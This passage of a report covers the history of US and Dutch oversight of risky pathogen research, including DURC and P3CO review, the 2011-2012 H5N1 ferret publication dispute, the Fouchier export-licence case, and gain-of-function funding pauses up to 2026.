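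The committee checks the researcher's answers and can overrule her on the effects. It then decides whether the project is dual use research of concern (DURC). This requires judgement, because the same list of mutations could help a hospital choose a drug and help an attacker defeat one. The university must report the decision to the funding agency within 30 days, even if the answer is no.

If the answer is yes, the committee weighs the benefits against the risks and the university works with the agency on a risk mitigation plan. They have 90 days to draft it, and the agency has 60 more days to approve the final version. The plan might require tighter security, a different experimental design, or tests to confirm that other antibiotics still work. It might also restrict how and where the microbiologist presents her results. The university then checks that she follows the plan and revises it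 if the results are unexpected.

The agency can ask for voluntary redaction, but the White House told the National Academies in June 2017 that no agency had reported using this option under the 2012 policy. NIH expected most dual use research of concern (DURC) to go ahead, and wrote that the aim of review was to promote responsible research, "not to restrict such research". It also acknowledged that committee members may have more practice judging the benefits of science than its risks.

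Slides from COGR, an association of research universities, describe Duke University's review of a dengue experiment. Duke's committee concluded that the project had no meaningful dual-use potential because it expected the experiment to weaken the virus and because fruit flies do not carry dengue. The scientist and laboratory staff took online training in dual-use research, NIH awarded the money, and the work went ahead unmodified.

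Dengue is not one of the 15 agents, so Duke was looking beyond the list. Institutions may do this, but ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* places these extra reviews outside federal oversight. Even for listed agents, federal checks are incomplete. All 15 are select agents, so the government knows which laboratories hold them, but the Select Agent Program does not oversee the DURC policies. Its inspectors could count the vials of plague in the microbiologist's laboratory without asking whether anyone had reviewed her experiment.

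### Departmental review of pandemic pathogens

In 2014 the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, and in 2016 NSABB recommended extra review for the small part of that research that could produce a pandemic pathogen. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for this review in 2017, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO).

P3CO defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. Such a pathogen counts as enhanced if laboratory work has increased its transmissibility or virulence. The framework excludes pathogens found in nature, surveillance work such as sequencing samples, and vaccine work such as producing fast-growing strains.

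According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an agency considering a proposal asks whether the researchers can be "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it refers the proposal to a group of HHS officials coordinated by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that prepares for health emergencies. The group applies eight criteria, including that the potential benefits justify the risks, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and that the laboratory can respond quickly to an accident or security breach.

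The group reviews only the proposals that the funding agency sends it. It then makes a recommendation but cannot block a grant, because the agency makes the decision. GAO found that NIAID had written the group's recommendations into the terms of the two awards it funded after review.

According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the group reviewed four projects while the framework was active, all from NIAID:

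| Project | Referred | Group's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; funding has since ended |
| Transmission of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; funding ended in August 2020 |
| Centres for influenza research and surveillance | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen part unacceptable as proposed | NIH funded the rest until March 2021 |
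| Undisclosed | 2024 | Enhanced-pathogen part unacceptable as proposed | NIAID funded none of it |

The two approved projects had passed peer review in 2013 and already had grants when the pause interrupted them, while the two that came to the group later lost their enhanced-pathogen work. GAO describes the 2019 project differently, reporting that the group found it acceptable with extra safeguards and that NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to other methods. In both accounts, NIH did not fund the riskiest experiments. This is the best evidence that departmental review changed what scientists did, though it rests on two cases. ASPR does not publish unfunded proposals, so outsiders can't check whether anyone did the experiments with other money.

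The public learned of the two approvals from the press. HHS and NIH publicised the projects soon after critics attacked the agencies' secrecy in the *Washington Post*, according to a *Science* story in UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. The agencies did not release the risk reviews.

### Reading the low numbers

Four referrals is few compared with the amount of research on dangerous pathogens. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH officials said the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents covered by the DURC policies between December 2017 and June 2024. The same grant may be counted in several years, but even if there were only 400 separate projects, four would be 1% of them. The comparison is rough because P3CO covers any pathogen that meets its definition, while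 the DURC policies cover only the agents on their list.

The number of projects that reviewers classed as dual use research of concern (DURC) would be more useful. Agencies report it regularly to the White House, but HHS has not made those reports public. GAO also learned that the Food and Drug Administration had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks.

The numbers may be low because very little work was risky enough to qualify, as the policies' designers intended. In training slides on the 2012 policy, Stony Brook University told its scientists to expect very few DURC projects. Review itself could also have lowered the count. When NIAID's committee decides that a proposal needs departmental review, it offers the researchers other options, including changing or removing the risky part. Researchers who did so would never appear in ASPR's total. If many did, review had a larger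 effect than four cases suggest, but HHS also does not publish how many did.

The other explanation is that the definitions and the people applying them missed risky work. GAO found that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. Under either interpretation, a proposal with a 30% chance of producing a more transmissible virus would escape review. NIH officials said the criteria were clear, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases, which suggests that the criteria needed explaining.

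None of the 15 agents covered by the DURC policies is a coronavirus, so the policies did not apply to research on SARS-CoV-2. CDC also left the ordinary virus off the select agent list, because listing it would have required laboratories to report every positive patient sample and use only registered facilities and vetted staff. The law limits emergency exemptions from these rules to 60 days.

In November 2021 CDC listed certain hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the older SARS virus, after an institution voluntarily disclosed planned research that could enhance SARS-CoV-2. The listing did not cover a hybrid of two SARS-CoV-2 strains that Boston University researchers reported in October 2022. A list can therefore miss a new danger when research on it is moving fastest, and listing the danger can slow the response to it.

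The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019) searched paper abstracts from 2012 to November 2018 for work that created, enhanced or studied especially worrying flu viruses, and found 17 papers from 14 laboratories. The count shows that this was an active field, but not that HHS overlooked 14 laboratories. P3CO began only in 2017, the search included work regardless of who funded it, and some of the viruses came from past pandemics and would not count as enhanced.

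It is easier to document missed cases than to show that little risky work existed, but nobody knows how many cases were missed. HHS could estimate the number by giving reviewers a random sample of proposals that NIAID did not refer, without telling them NIAID's decision, and counting how many they would have referred.

NSABB reviewed the policies at about the same time as GAO and approved its report, with minor changes, on 27 January 2023 (Dev, *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*). The board thought P3CO's definitions were too narrow because they covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. NSABB (2023) also found that no similar framework covered enhanced animal or plant pathogens, and that public trust required more openness.

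NSABB thought the HHS group appeared to have the right expertise, but GAO could not tell because HHS kept the members' names and qualifications confidential. HHS did so partly because staff had received threats over gain-of-function research. GAO asked HHS to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about how the group worked. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with these requests, and had not carried out either by December 2025.

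Review also relies on scientists to recognise problems. Chemistry World's *Regulations may overlook studies of concern and needlessly hamper other work* reports the National Academies' view that most life scientists know little about biosecurity, and that the focus on 15 agents and seven experiments misses some concerns. A scientist who has never considered misuse can fill in a review form honestly but incorrectly.

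### Horsepox: outside the list

In 2018, virologists at the University of Alberta described in *PLOS ONE* how they had built a live horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that scientists believe no longer exists in nature. The American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories.

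Even if an American university had recreated horsepox with a federal grant, the DURC policies would not have required a review, because horsepox was not a listed agent and the rule on recreating extinct agents covered only those on the list. The usual explanation for why US review did not apply is that the work was privately funded. P3CO does cover only research that HHS might fund, but the 2014 DURC policy applied to any project with a listed agent at an institution that received US life-science funding, whoever paid for that project.

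US rules do not cover foreign research without US funding. White House officials also could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens in the United States is privately funded. When they designed P3CO, they believed that the federal government funded most such research.

Adding horsepox to the list would have closed only part of the gap, because the danger came from a method that might also work for a related virus, and a list of agents covers methods poorly.

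### EcoHealth: a condition that depended on reporting

EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit, had an NIH grant to study the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people, and did some of the work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH officials told GAO that P3CO did not apply, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people and the planned experiments were unlikely to make them more dangerous to humans. A 2013 study had found a bat coronavirus that could infect human cells in the laboratory. That is weaker evidence than a human infection, but it shows how much the decision depended on the funder's judgement.

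EcoHealth's second annual report described chimeras, viruses that combine parts of different viruses. NIH staff saw a risk that the departmental rules did not cover, so they added a condition to the next year's award, in 2016. If a chimera grew more than ten times as well as the original virus, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and tell NIH immediately.

The condition worked only if EcoHealth reported a breach and NIH noticed it. In January 2023 the HHS inspector general concluded that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively or acted in time (Fera 2023, *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*). EcoHealth's fifth-year report had arrived nearly two years late. It described an experiment in which mice infected with a chimeric virus became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth should have reported this result immediately.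 EcoHealth replied that it had included the result in its 2018 report and that NIH had raised no objection.

Either NIH had the result for three years without acting on it, as EcoHealth's account implies, or, as NIH's account implies, EcoHealth broke a safety condition and NIH did not find out until it received an overdue report. Either way, the limit did not stop the work in time. NIH says the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and barred it from federal money for five years in January 2025, more than eight years after NIH set the condition.

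NIH normally learned about experiments from grantees' annual reports. An AI company that grants restricted access for a stated purpose can often check how the model is actually used, because it runs the model and can monitor requests.

### The 2024 policy and NIH's 2026 draft

In May 2024 the White House replaced the DURC policies and P3CO with a single policy. It covered many more agents than the old list of 15 and kept departmental review for the most dangerous enhanced pathogens. Institutions had a year to prepare. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024), a report for Congress, listed several options, including waiting to see how agencies carried out the policy.

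On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it. In June 2025 NIH suspended funding for projects involving dangerous gain-of-function research. The replacement policy came in July 2026, so the 2024 rules lasted about 14 months, and the suspension overlapped with almost all of that period. Even if HHS published good records, it would be hard to tell which changes in behaviour came from the review rules and which from the suspension.

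Gillum (2025) thought that the executive order and the proposed Risky Research Review Act shared an older weakness. Both focused on the start of a project and on physical things such as pathogens and laboratory access, whereas some experiments now happen on laptops and DNA sequences can cross borders as data. The act would create a board of nine reviewers, only one of whom would need a background in biosafety.

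NIH has proposed new duties for the biosafety committees on which the Fink report first relied. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, sets out a draft policy to replace its genetic engineering guidelines, which are nearly 50 years old. The draft would cover laboratory research on any biohazard, including unmodified germs that cause human disease, and would assign projects to federal, institutional or investigator oversight according to risk. If an institution receives any NIH money, the policy would apply to all its research of this kind, including privately funded projects. CITI Program (2026), which trains research staff, notes that institutions would also face new requirements on incident reporting and documentation.

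NIH took comments on the draft until 19 October 2026, and the rules would take effect six months after it publishes a final version. The draft deals mainly with safety, so a committee could approve a well-contained experiment without considering what someone else might do with the results. The rules would still not cover companies with no NIH funding, and NIH asked for ideas on how to persuade them to comply voluntarily.

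Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions it funds for genetic engineering research to post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings online. Outsiders should be able to use those minutes to count how often committees change or reject a project.

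## The dispute over publishing the H5N1 bird flu experiments

Review at the proposal stage did not catch the two H5N1 bird flu experiments, so by the time they worried US officials in 2011, only publication was left to control. The government tried to withhold part of each paper from the public while sharing it with flu specialists, but gave up within about four months.

H5N1 began infecting people in 1997. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. That is a death rate of 59%, but the real rate may be lower because mild cases often go uncounted. Nearly everyone who fell ill had caught the virus from poultry. Scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily between people.

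### Two papers and two votes

NIH paid two teams to investigate. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced a virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a phrase that *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes in its account of the press coverage. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

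The government asked NSABB for advice. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. In an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members said they feared that a person, organisation or government could use the details to start a pandemic deadlier than the 1918 flu. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

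The board had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. HHS passed on the advice as a request, and the journals held off on publishing the papers. HHS also said it was working on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

Participants at a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012 took the opposite view. The 22 scientists and health officials, from 11 countries, accepted that someone could misuse the results but still wanted both papers published in full. They did not think redaction would work. According to MDedge, Fouchier told a public meeting the same month that his virus spread less easily and caused milder disease than early press reports had suggested. Both authors then revised their manuscripts.

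NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had clarified some scientific points. NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the health secretary accepted this advice in April. *Nature* put Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

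The board's official reason for changing its mind between December and March, given in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), was that new information had altered the balance of risk and benefit. Besides the revised papers, members had unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field and a classified security briefing. Outsiders could check neither the data nor the briefing at the time, but they could compare the original and revised papers. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, thinks the revisions were probably slight, mostly removing certain terms and stressing the benefits.

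Ken Berns, a virologist on the board, gave a blunter explanation in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said redaction could not work because there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job. Both explanations can be true. But if Berns is right, the 12 votes are weaker evidence that the majority thought the paper was safe, because some members may have had no other practical option.

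### Why redaction failed

Sharing the missing part of a redacted paper requires a system for deciding who may read it, verifying their identities, and sending it to them lawfully. No such system existed in December 2011. At the end of March 2012, the board was still calling for one and noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

Under the Reagan policy, classification was the only alternative to open publication. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, classification made little sense here because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories. The remaining option was a kind of voluntary secrecy, but the law made no provision for it and some laws hindered it.

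Export law controls the transfer of sensitive technical information to other countries, but it generally exempts information that anyone can obtain. European Union rules, which Charatsis quotes, define this as information available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Details that go only to approved readers don't meet that definition, so a government might have needed licences to share them with foreign flu laboratories. The countries where H5N1 was circulating in poultry were mostly the ones that needed the details. Open-records law created the opposite problem. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, a federal agency must give its records to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies, so an agency that kept the withheld details might have had to release them on request.

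The journals' editors, peer reviewers, government officials and the board itself had also already seen the drafts, and an audience in Malta had heard Fouchier describe his findings. He later stopped discussing the disputed details, but that could not undo the earlier disclosures. This argument is weaker than the legal one, because a few dozen professionals who have read a manuscript are a much smaller risk than a free download. Their access is little evidence of how much risk wider publication would add.

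Secrecy could also have damaged relations with the countries that supply flu samples. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, governments had agreed on a framework under which countries share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits in return. In December 2011 WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine that agreement. By March 2012 NSABB's majority worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health.

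Software companies have an easier time with this. A company that finds a flaw can usually write privately to whoever maintains the program, because that is often one organisation with a known address. The H5N1 details, however, might have been useful to any laboratory testing sick birds.

### The Dutch licence case

Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government also had a legal means of stopping the paper, though only through export controls. EU export rules cover H5N1 and related technology, so the government treated sending the manuscript to *Science* in the United States as an export that needed a licence.

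Fouchier at first said, "We will not apply for an export permit," according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 for publishing without an export licence, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest on 24 April 2012, and the government granted the licence without conditions three days later.

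Fouchier went to court anyway to establish that he had never needed the export licence. The case depended on whether his work fell under either of two exemptions in the EU rules, one for basic scientific research and one for information in the public domain. He argued that the work was basic research because he aimed to learn the general principles of how flu becomes airborne, and that the information was already public because he had used published methods.

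The foreign ministry replied that the individual experiments had practical objectives even if the overall aim was general. It added that known methods could still produce new results, and that the journals' willingness to publish showed these results were new.

In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem agreed with the ministry. It held that judges should read the exemptions narrowly because the main purpose of the rules is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It considered showing how a flu virus could become transmissible between mammals a practical goal. The judges accepted that licensing could delay science but gave priority to non-proliferation. By this reasoning, hardly any pathogen experiment would seem to count as basic research, since almost every experiment sets out to make something happen.

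Fouchier's public case for the work did not help him claim the exemption, which became harder to claim the more useful the results were to public health. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier sometimes called the work fundamental research and at other times said it would help prevent bird flu or lead to vaccines.

The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015 without deciding whether publication needs a licence. It said the Haarlem judges should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had received an unconditional licence and a win could not have improved his position. According to van der Bruggen, scientists generally believe that the old rules still apply. Someone who wants a ruling on whether publication needs a licence would have to go to court before applying for one or after being refused one.

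The government took the same view of the rules. In October 2015 a minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the ruling left the export-control system intact and that researchers must still check whether they need a licence before publishing (*Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD)*, 2015). This could affect many papers, since the European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists publish about 100 manuscripts a year containing information about pathogens on the EU list. The minister's answer did not include the number of licence applications since 2012, which would show whether the rule changed what scientists do.

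In a letter that month, part of the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015), ministers admitted that the licence is a poor tool because it applies only at the end of a project and provides no early assessment of risk. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed an advisory committee that scientists could consult at any stage. Ministers declined, saying research institutions and existing government offices could do the job. Van der Bruggen, who had worked at the academy, objected that those offices were part of the government and therefore not independent.

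### The arguments for and against

The two sides disagreed about facts as well as values. The main factual dispute was whether Fouchier's airborne virus was also highly lethal. The 12 members who voted to publish thought neither paper described a virus that was both airborne and highly lethal. The six who voted against thought Fouchier's virus appeared as harmful as the original H5N1 strain. The Congressional Research Service reports that in ferrets it caused less severe disease than ordinary seasonal flu, and that ferrets that had already had seasonal flu were immune. If the same is true in people, the December vote looks too cautious, but ferrets are an imperfect guide and testing the virus on people would be unethical.

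They also disagreed about whether the results would help health officials. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes Fouchier's main argument, which was that countries finding the same mutations in local birds would know to stamp out the outbreak aggressively. Each of the mutations he identified had already appeared in natural H5N1 viruses, though not all in the same virus. Collins agreed that the information had clear value and had to reach the people who could use it.

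NSABB's minority doubted this. They argued that natural viruses might become transmissible through different mutations from the laboratory ones, so looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They also thought surveillance was too slow to spot a highly transmissible strain before it had spread. Kawaoka partly shared the first concern, saying that it was more important to look for dangerous traits than for specific genetic changes. His view weakens the case for publishing the exact list of mutations.

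Fouchier argued that terrorists had much easier options than re-engineering a flu virus. This is probably true of most terrorists, but it is a weaker answer to the board's worry about governments, which have more skill and money. The Congressional Research Service said that repeating the work would take further skill even with the paper in hand, but that a published method could help people who would never have worked it out themselves.

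Both sides can find support in what has happened since. More than 14 years after publication, nobody is publicly known to have used either paper to cause harm. Defenders of publication count this in their favour, but by the rule of three, the record is too short to rule out a rate of about one misuse every five years. As evidence of benefits, defenders can point to the inventory of H5N1 genetic changes that CDC drew up in 2012 so that laboratories could compare their samples with it. But Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and prominent critic of the experiments, has argued that the same mutation can have different effects in different strains, which makes it an unreliable warning sign. As late as October 2015, the Dutch government told parliament only that knowledge from such experiments could help develop vaccines, drugs and tests.

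Critics' main argument gradually shifted from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents, particularly after the 2014 incidents with live anthrax and forgotten smallpox samples (van der Bruggen, 2015, *Gain-of-Function Debate*). Redacting a paper does not stop a virus from escaping the laboratory that made it. Flu researchers had already voluntarily paused the work for a year before these incidents, and the US government paused funding after them.

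### The botulinum toxin that needed no secrecy

In 2013 scientists in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. According to their papers, no existing antitoxin neutralised it. They asked to keep the toxin's genetic sequence out of a public database when they published, because the sequence could help someone make the toxin without first getting hold of the bacterium, and the journal agreed.

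This was an easier case for redaction than H5N1 because the authors wanted it and could leave out the one sensitive sequence without spoiling the rest of the paper. But other laboratories needed that sequence to check the claim about antitoxins.

The claim turned out to be wrong. Government scientists later found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. This removed the main reason for secrecy, and the sequence is now public.

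*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* uses the case to argue that withholding the sequence looked responsible but may have increased risk. While the sequence stayed private, few people could test the claim that the toxin had no antidote, and researchers working on treatments had less to go on. Meanwhile, any would-be poisoner could read in the published papers that such a toxin existed. Had the toxin really been untreatable, withholding the sequence might have been justified despite these drawbacks, at least until someone developed an antitoxin. But the scientists who withheld it could not know whether the toxin was treatable until others had studied it.

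It might have been better to send the sequence immediately to several laboratories that could test antitoxins, and to set a date for reviewing whether it should stay secret. That would have required a much smaller version of the controlled channel that HHS failed to set up for H5N1.

### What journals and preprint servers catch

Journals had prepared for such cases. In February 2003, a little over a year after the anthrax letters, a group of editors issued a joint statement on security. *Dual dual-use research of concern* lists principles that match it: papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, journals should be able to review sensitive manuscripts properly, and editors should change or refuse a paper if its potential harm outweighs its benefits. These principles were hard to follow together for the H5N1 papers, because NSABB wanted to remove the details others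 would need to reproduce the experiments.

Few journals turned the statement into rules. A survey of 400 journals described in *One Study, Two Paths* got 155 replies, and only 12 of those journals (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use research. The true share was lower if journals without a policy were less likely to answer. Nearly a decade after the H5N1 dispute, *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* still found written policies at only a minority of life-science journals.

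*COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* reports that journals and reviewers hardly ever reject papers on security grounds, but nobody has a good count. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* looked for evidence in 2014 and found no systematic data on how often reviews flag papers or what the outcomes are. The best-known disputed papers, including the H5N1 studies, the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus and the horsepox synthesis, were all published. Editors typically asked for more information about safety and security measures and often ran an editorial on the scientific value of the work.

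Those famous cases are a biased sample, because a paper that an editor quietly rejected or an author decided not to submit would have caused no public dispute to study. Each year, a journal could publish how many manuscripts its screening flagged, changed and refused, without naming any of them.

Authors can also avoid journals, at least at first, by posting a manuscript on a preprint server, which makes papers public before peer review. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much sensitive material biologists post on bioRxiv, the main server in their field. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025, searched the titles and abstracts for words from US and international control lists, such as the names of dangerous pathogens, and were left with 2,361. An AI model, GPT-4.1, scored each of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria.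 The researchers flagged any paper that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion over three runs.

The model flagged 232 papers, or 23% of the ones it read. It read only papers that had passed the keyword search. If the same share held for all 2,361 papers that passed, the model would flag about 550, or roughly 1% of the full collection. The search will also have missed papers that describe risky work in other words.

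Even the 1% figure is uncertain. A second AI model scored the keyword-selected papers about six times lower on average than GPT-4.1 did, so the number of flagged papers depends heavily on which model does the scoring. GPT-4.1's own scores also varied from run to run, and for none of the 17 criteria were they as consistent as statisticians usually want for firm conclusions. Nobody checked the flags by hand on a large scale, and a title and abstract rarely contain the methods someone would need to repeat an experiment.

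Sharma and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not claim that the flagged papers are dangerous. Their results show that software can do a first pass over a whole server, but that a human expert would then have to read hundreds of papers to assess what it flagged. They recommend leaving summaries open to everyone while restricting access to the riskiest methods, which is roughly what HHS set out to do with the H5N1 papers in December 2011.

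## Pauses and bans on gain-of-function funding

Reviewers assess projects one at a time and let most go ahead. But four times since 2012, scientists or the US government have stopped a whole class of experiments.

| Stop | Trigger | Scope | Projects known to be affected | Condition for ending | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, 2012 to January 2013 | Outcry over the H5N1 ferret experiments | H5N1 bird flu research | Voluntary, so no official list | The researchers' own decision | New US rules in February 2013 |
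| Federal funding pause, October 2014 to December 2017 | Accidents in government laboratories | Federal money for making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | At least two flu projects stopped and one coronavirus project cleared | A new government policy | Departmental review under P3CO |
| Suspension, since May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research | 40 suspended in July 2025, and several more later | A new policy, then guidance and a working review board | The July 2026 policy |
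| Ban, July 2026 | The same order | The same research, now permanently | The 40 remain paused | None, but officials must review the policy at least every four years | Not applicable |

### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

Scientists began the 2012 pause themselves. After critics accused Fouchier and Kawaoka of recklessness over their H5N1 experiments, the two men and their colleagues agreed to stop temporarily, according to ASBMB, the American biochemists' society. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed in January 2013, and that on 21 February the government published two documents setting out new rules for work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens. The pause was quick to arrange because the researchers already knew which experiments it covered. It bound only those who had agreed to it and gave officials about a year to write rules.

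The federal pause of October 2014 followed several accidents. Besides the anthrax and smallpox incidents of that summer, flu researchers at CDC had contaminated samples of a fairly harmless bird flu virus with H5N1. None of these pathogens had been enhanced, but the accidents still counted against gain-of-function research because they showed that well-funded laboratories make basic mistakes, and the same mistake with a virus that spreads easily between people could start a pandemic.

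The White House said the government would not fund new research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or contagious. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Kansas City radio station KCUR (2014) reported that the White House also encouraged people already doing such work, with or without federal money, to stop voluntarily. Some of them said NIH had sent them "cease-and-desist" letters, so researchers with grants may not have felt free to continue.

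The 2014 pause had no fixed end date. The Congressional Research Service noted that it would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy on the research, which took 38 months. *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens* (Grens) reports that the government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the P3CO rules were ready. The two flu projects that then went through departmental review did not get their money until 2019, so their pause lasted more than four years.

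Even a blanket pause required NIH, which funded the research, to decide case by case which experiments it covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes one such decision, about bat coronavirus research that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group, but its account draws on NIH's own emails. The scientists proposed to insert fragments of bat coronaviruses into a laboratory copy of the MERS virus and test whether the resulting viruses could infect animal and human cells. MERS was one of the three paused viruses, so NIH managers referred the proposal to an internal committee, which let it go ahead. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, counts the Wuhan work as gain-of-function research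 that NIH funded throughout the pause. The committee evidently read the definition more narrowly.

Virologists who opposed the 2014 pause worried most about people early in their careers. A graduate student whose project stops for three years may never finish it, and talented newcomers may choose a field with fewer interruptions. Nobody knows how many researchers left, but NZ Herald describes a virologist who had just completed bird flu studies at the University of Maryland when the pause began and who told his wife that it might be time to leave academic research.

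### The 2025 suspension

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. Its supporters included NIH's new director, Jay Bhattacharya, who believes that gain-of-function research in Wuhan created the virus that causes COVID-19. Other scientists think the evidence points to infected animals as the source. At the signing, Bhattacharya said that gain-of-function research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one through an accidental leak.

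The order widened the definition of the research it targeted, ended federal funding for that research in countries of concern such as China, and told agencies to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Two days later NIH stopped considering new awards. In June NIH announced that it would terminate projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspend the rest, including unfunded collaborations. Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that scientists had until the end of the month to say whether their grants complied.

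In July NIH suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis (TB) and HIV, counted at least 22 on TB. It also reported that Matthew Memoli, NIH's deputy director, had sent the White House a letter listing 172 more awards for possible suspension.

TB projects fell under the definition because of its wording. Scientists commonly study how the bacterium survives an antibiotic by changing its genes and seeing which versions live. Some of those versions will be resistant, and creating resistance is one of the outcomes on the government's list. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 TB awards for this reason. According to Treatment Action Group, other suspended studies aimed to weaken the bacterium. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that scientists use the same procedures to strengthen and to weaken pathogens, often within one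 study, so a rule meant to restrict one kind of work is likely to restrict the other.

There is a reasonable case for caution about drug resistance, because TB is low-risk partly thanks to the antibiotics that cure it, and a strain that no drug could treat would be more dangerous. But TB also spreads slowly, resistant strains already circulate, and the suspended projects had passed peer review and safety checks. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to Bhattacharya on behalf of 40 organisations that NIH had halted experiments that TB researchers had carried out safely for more than 40 years. TB killed about 1.3 million people in the year before the suspension. Studies like these affect that figure slowly and indirectly, so stopping them does harm, but the harm can't be stated as a number of deaths.

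NIH's leaders and staff disagreed over which projects to suspend. According to NIH's account, in a post reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIAID identified projects that might meet the definition, and its staff then "inappropriately" shortened the list by judging which ones actually did. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. In Treatment Action Group's account, which cites the *Washington Post*, Memoli added nearly a dozen TB studies that NIH's experts had judged safe.

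Critics of gain-of-function research were unhappy with the list too. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who had called the order a "major step", told Britschgi that the officials in charge of virology had failed to report their projects. He said dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and continued. Ebright is a committed opponent of this research, and his count depends on his own reading of the definition. Still, his complaint is compatible with NIH's statement that it paused the full list, because the list would omit any projects that staff didn't report.

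If Ebright is right, the suspension stopped many experiments with little pandemic potential but let the kind that prompted the order continue. It would have had most of the drawbacks of a ban without most of the safety benefits. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH on the new policy until NIH let him go in August 2025, described internal arguments about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds.

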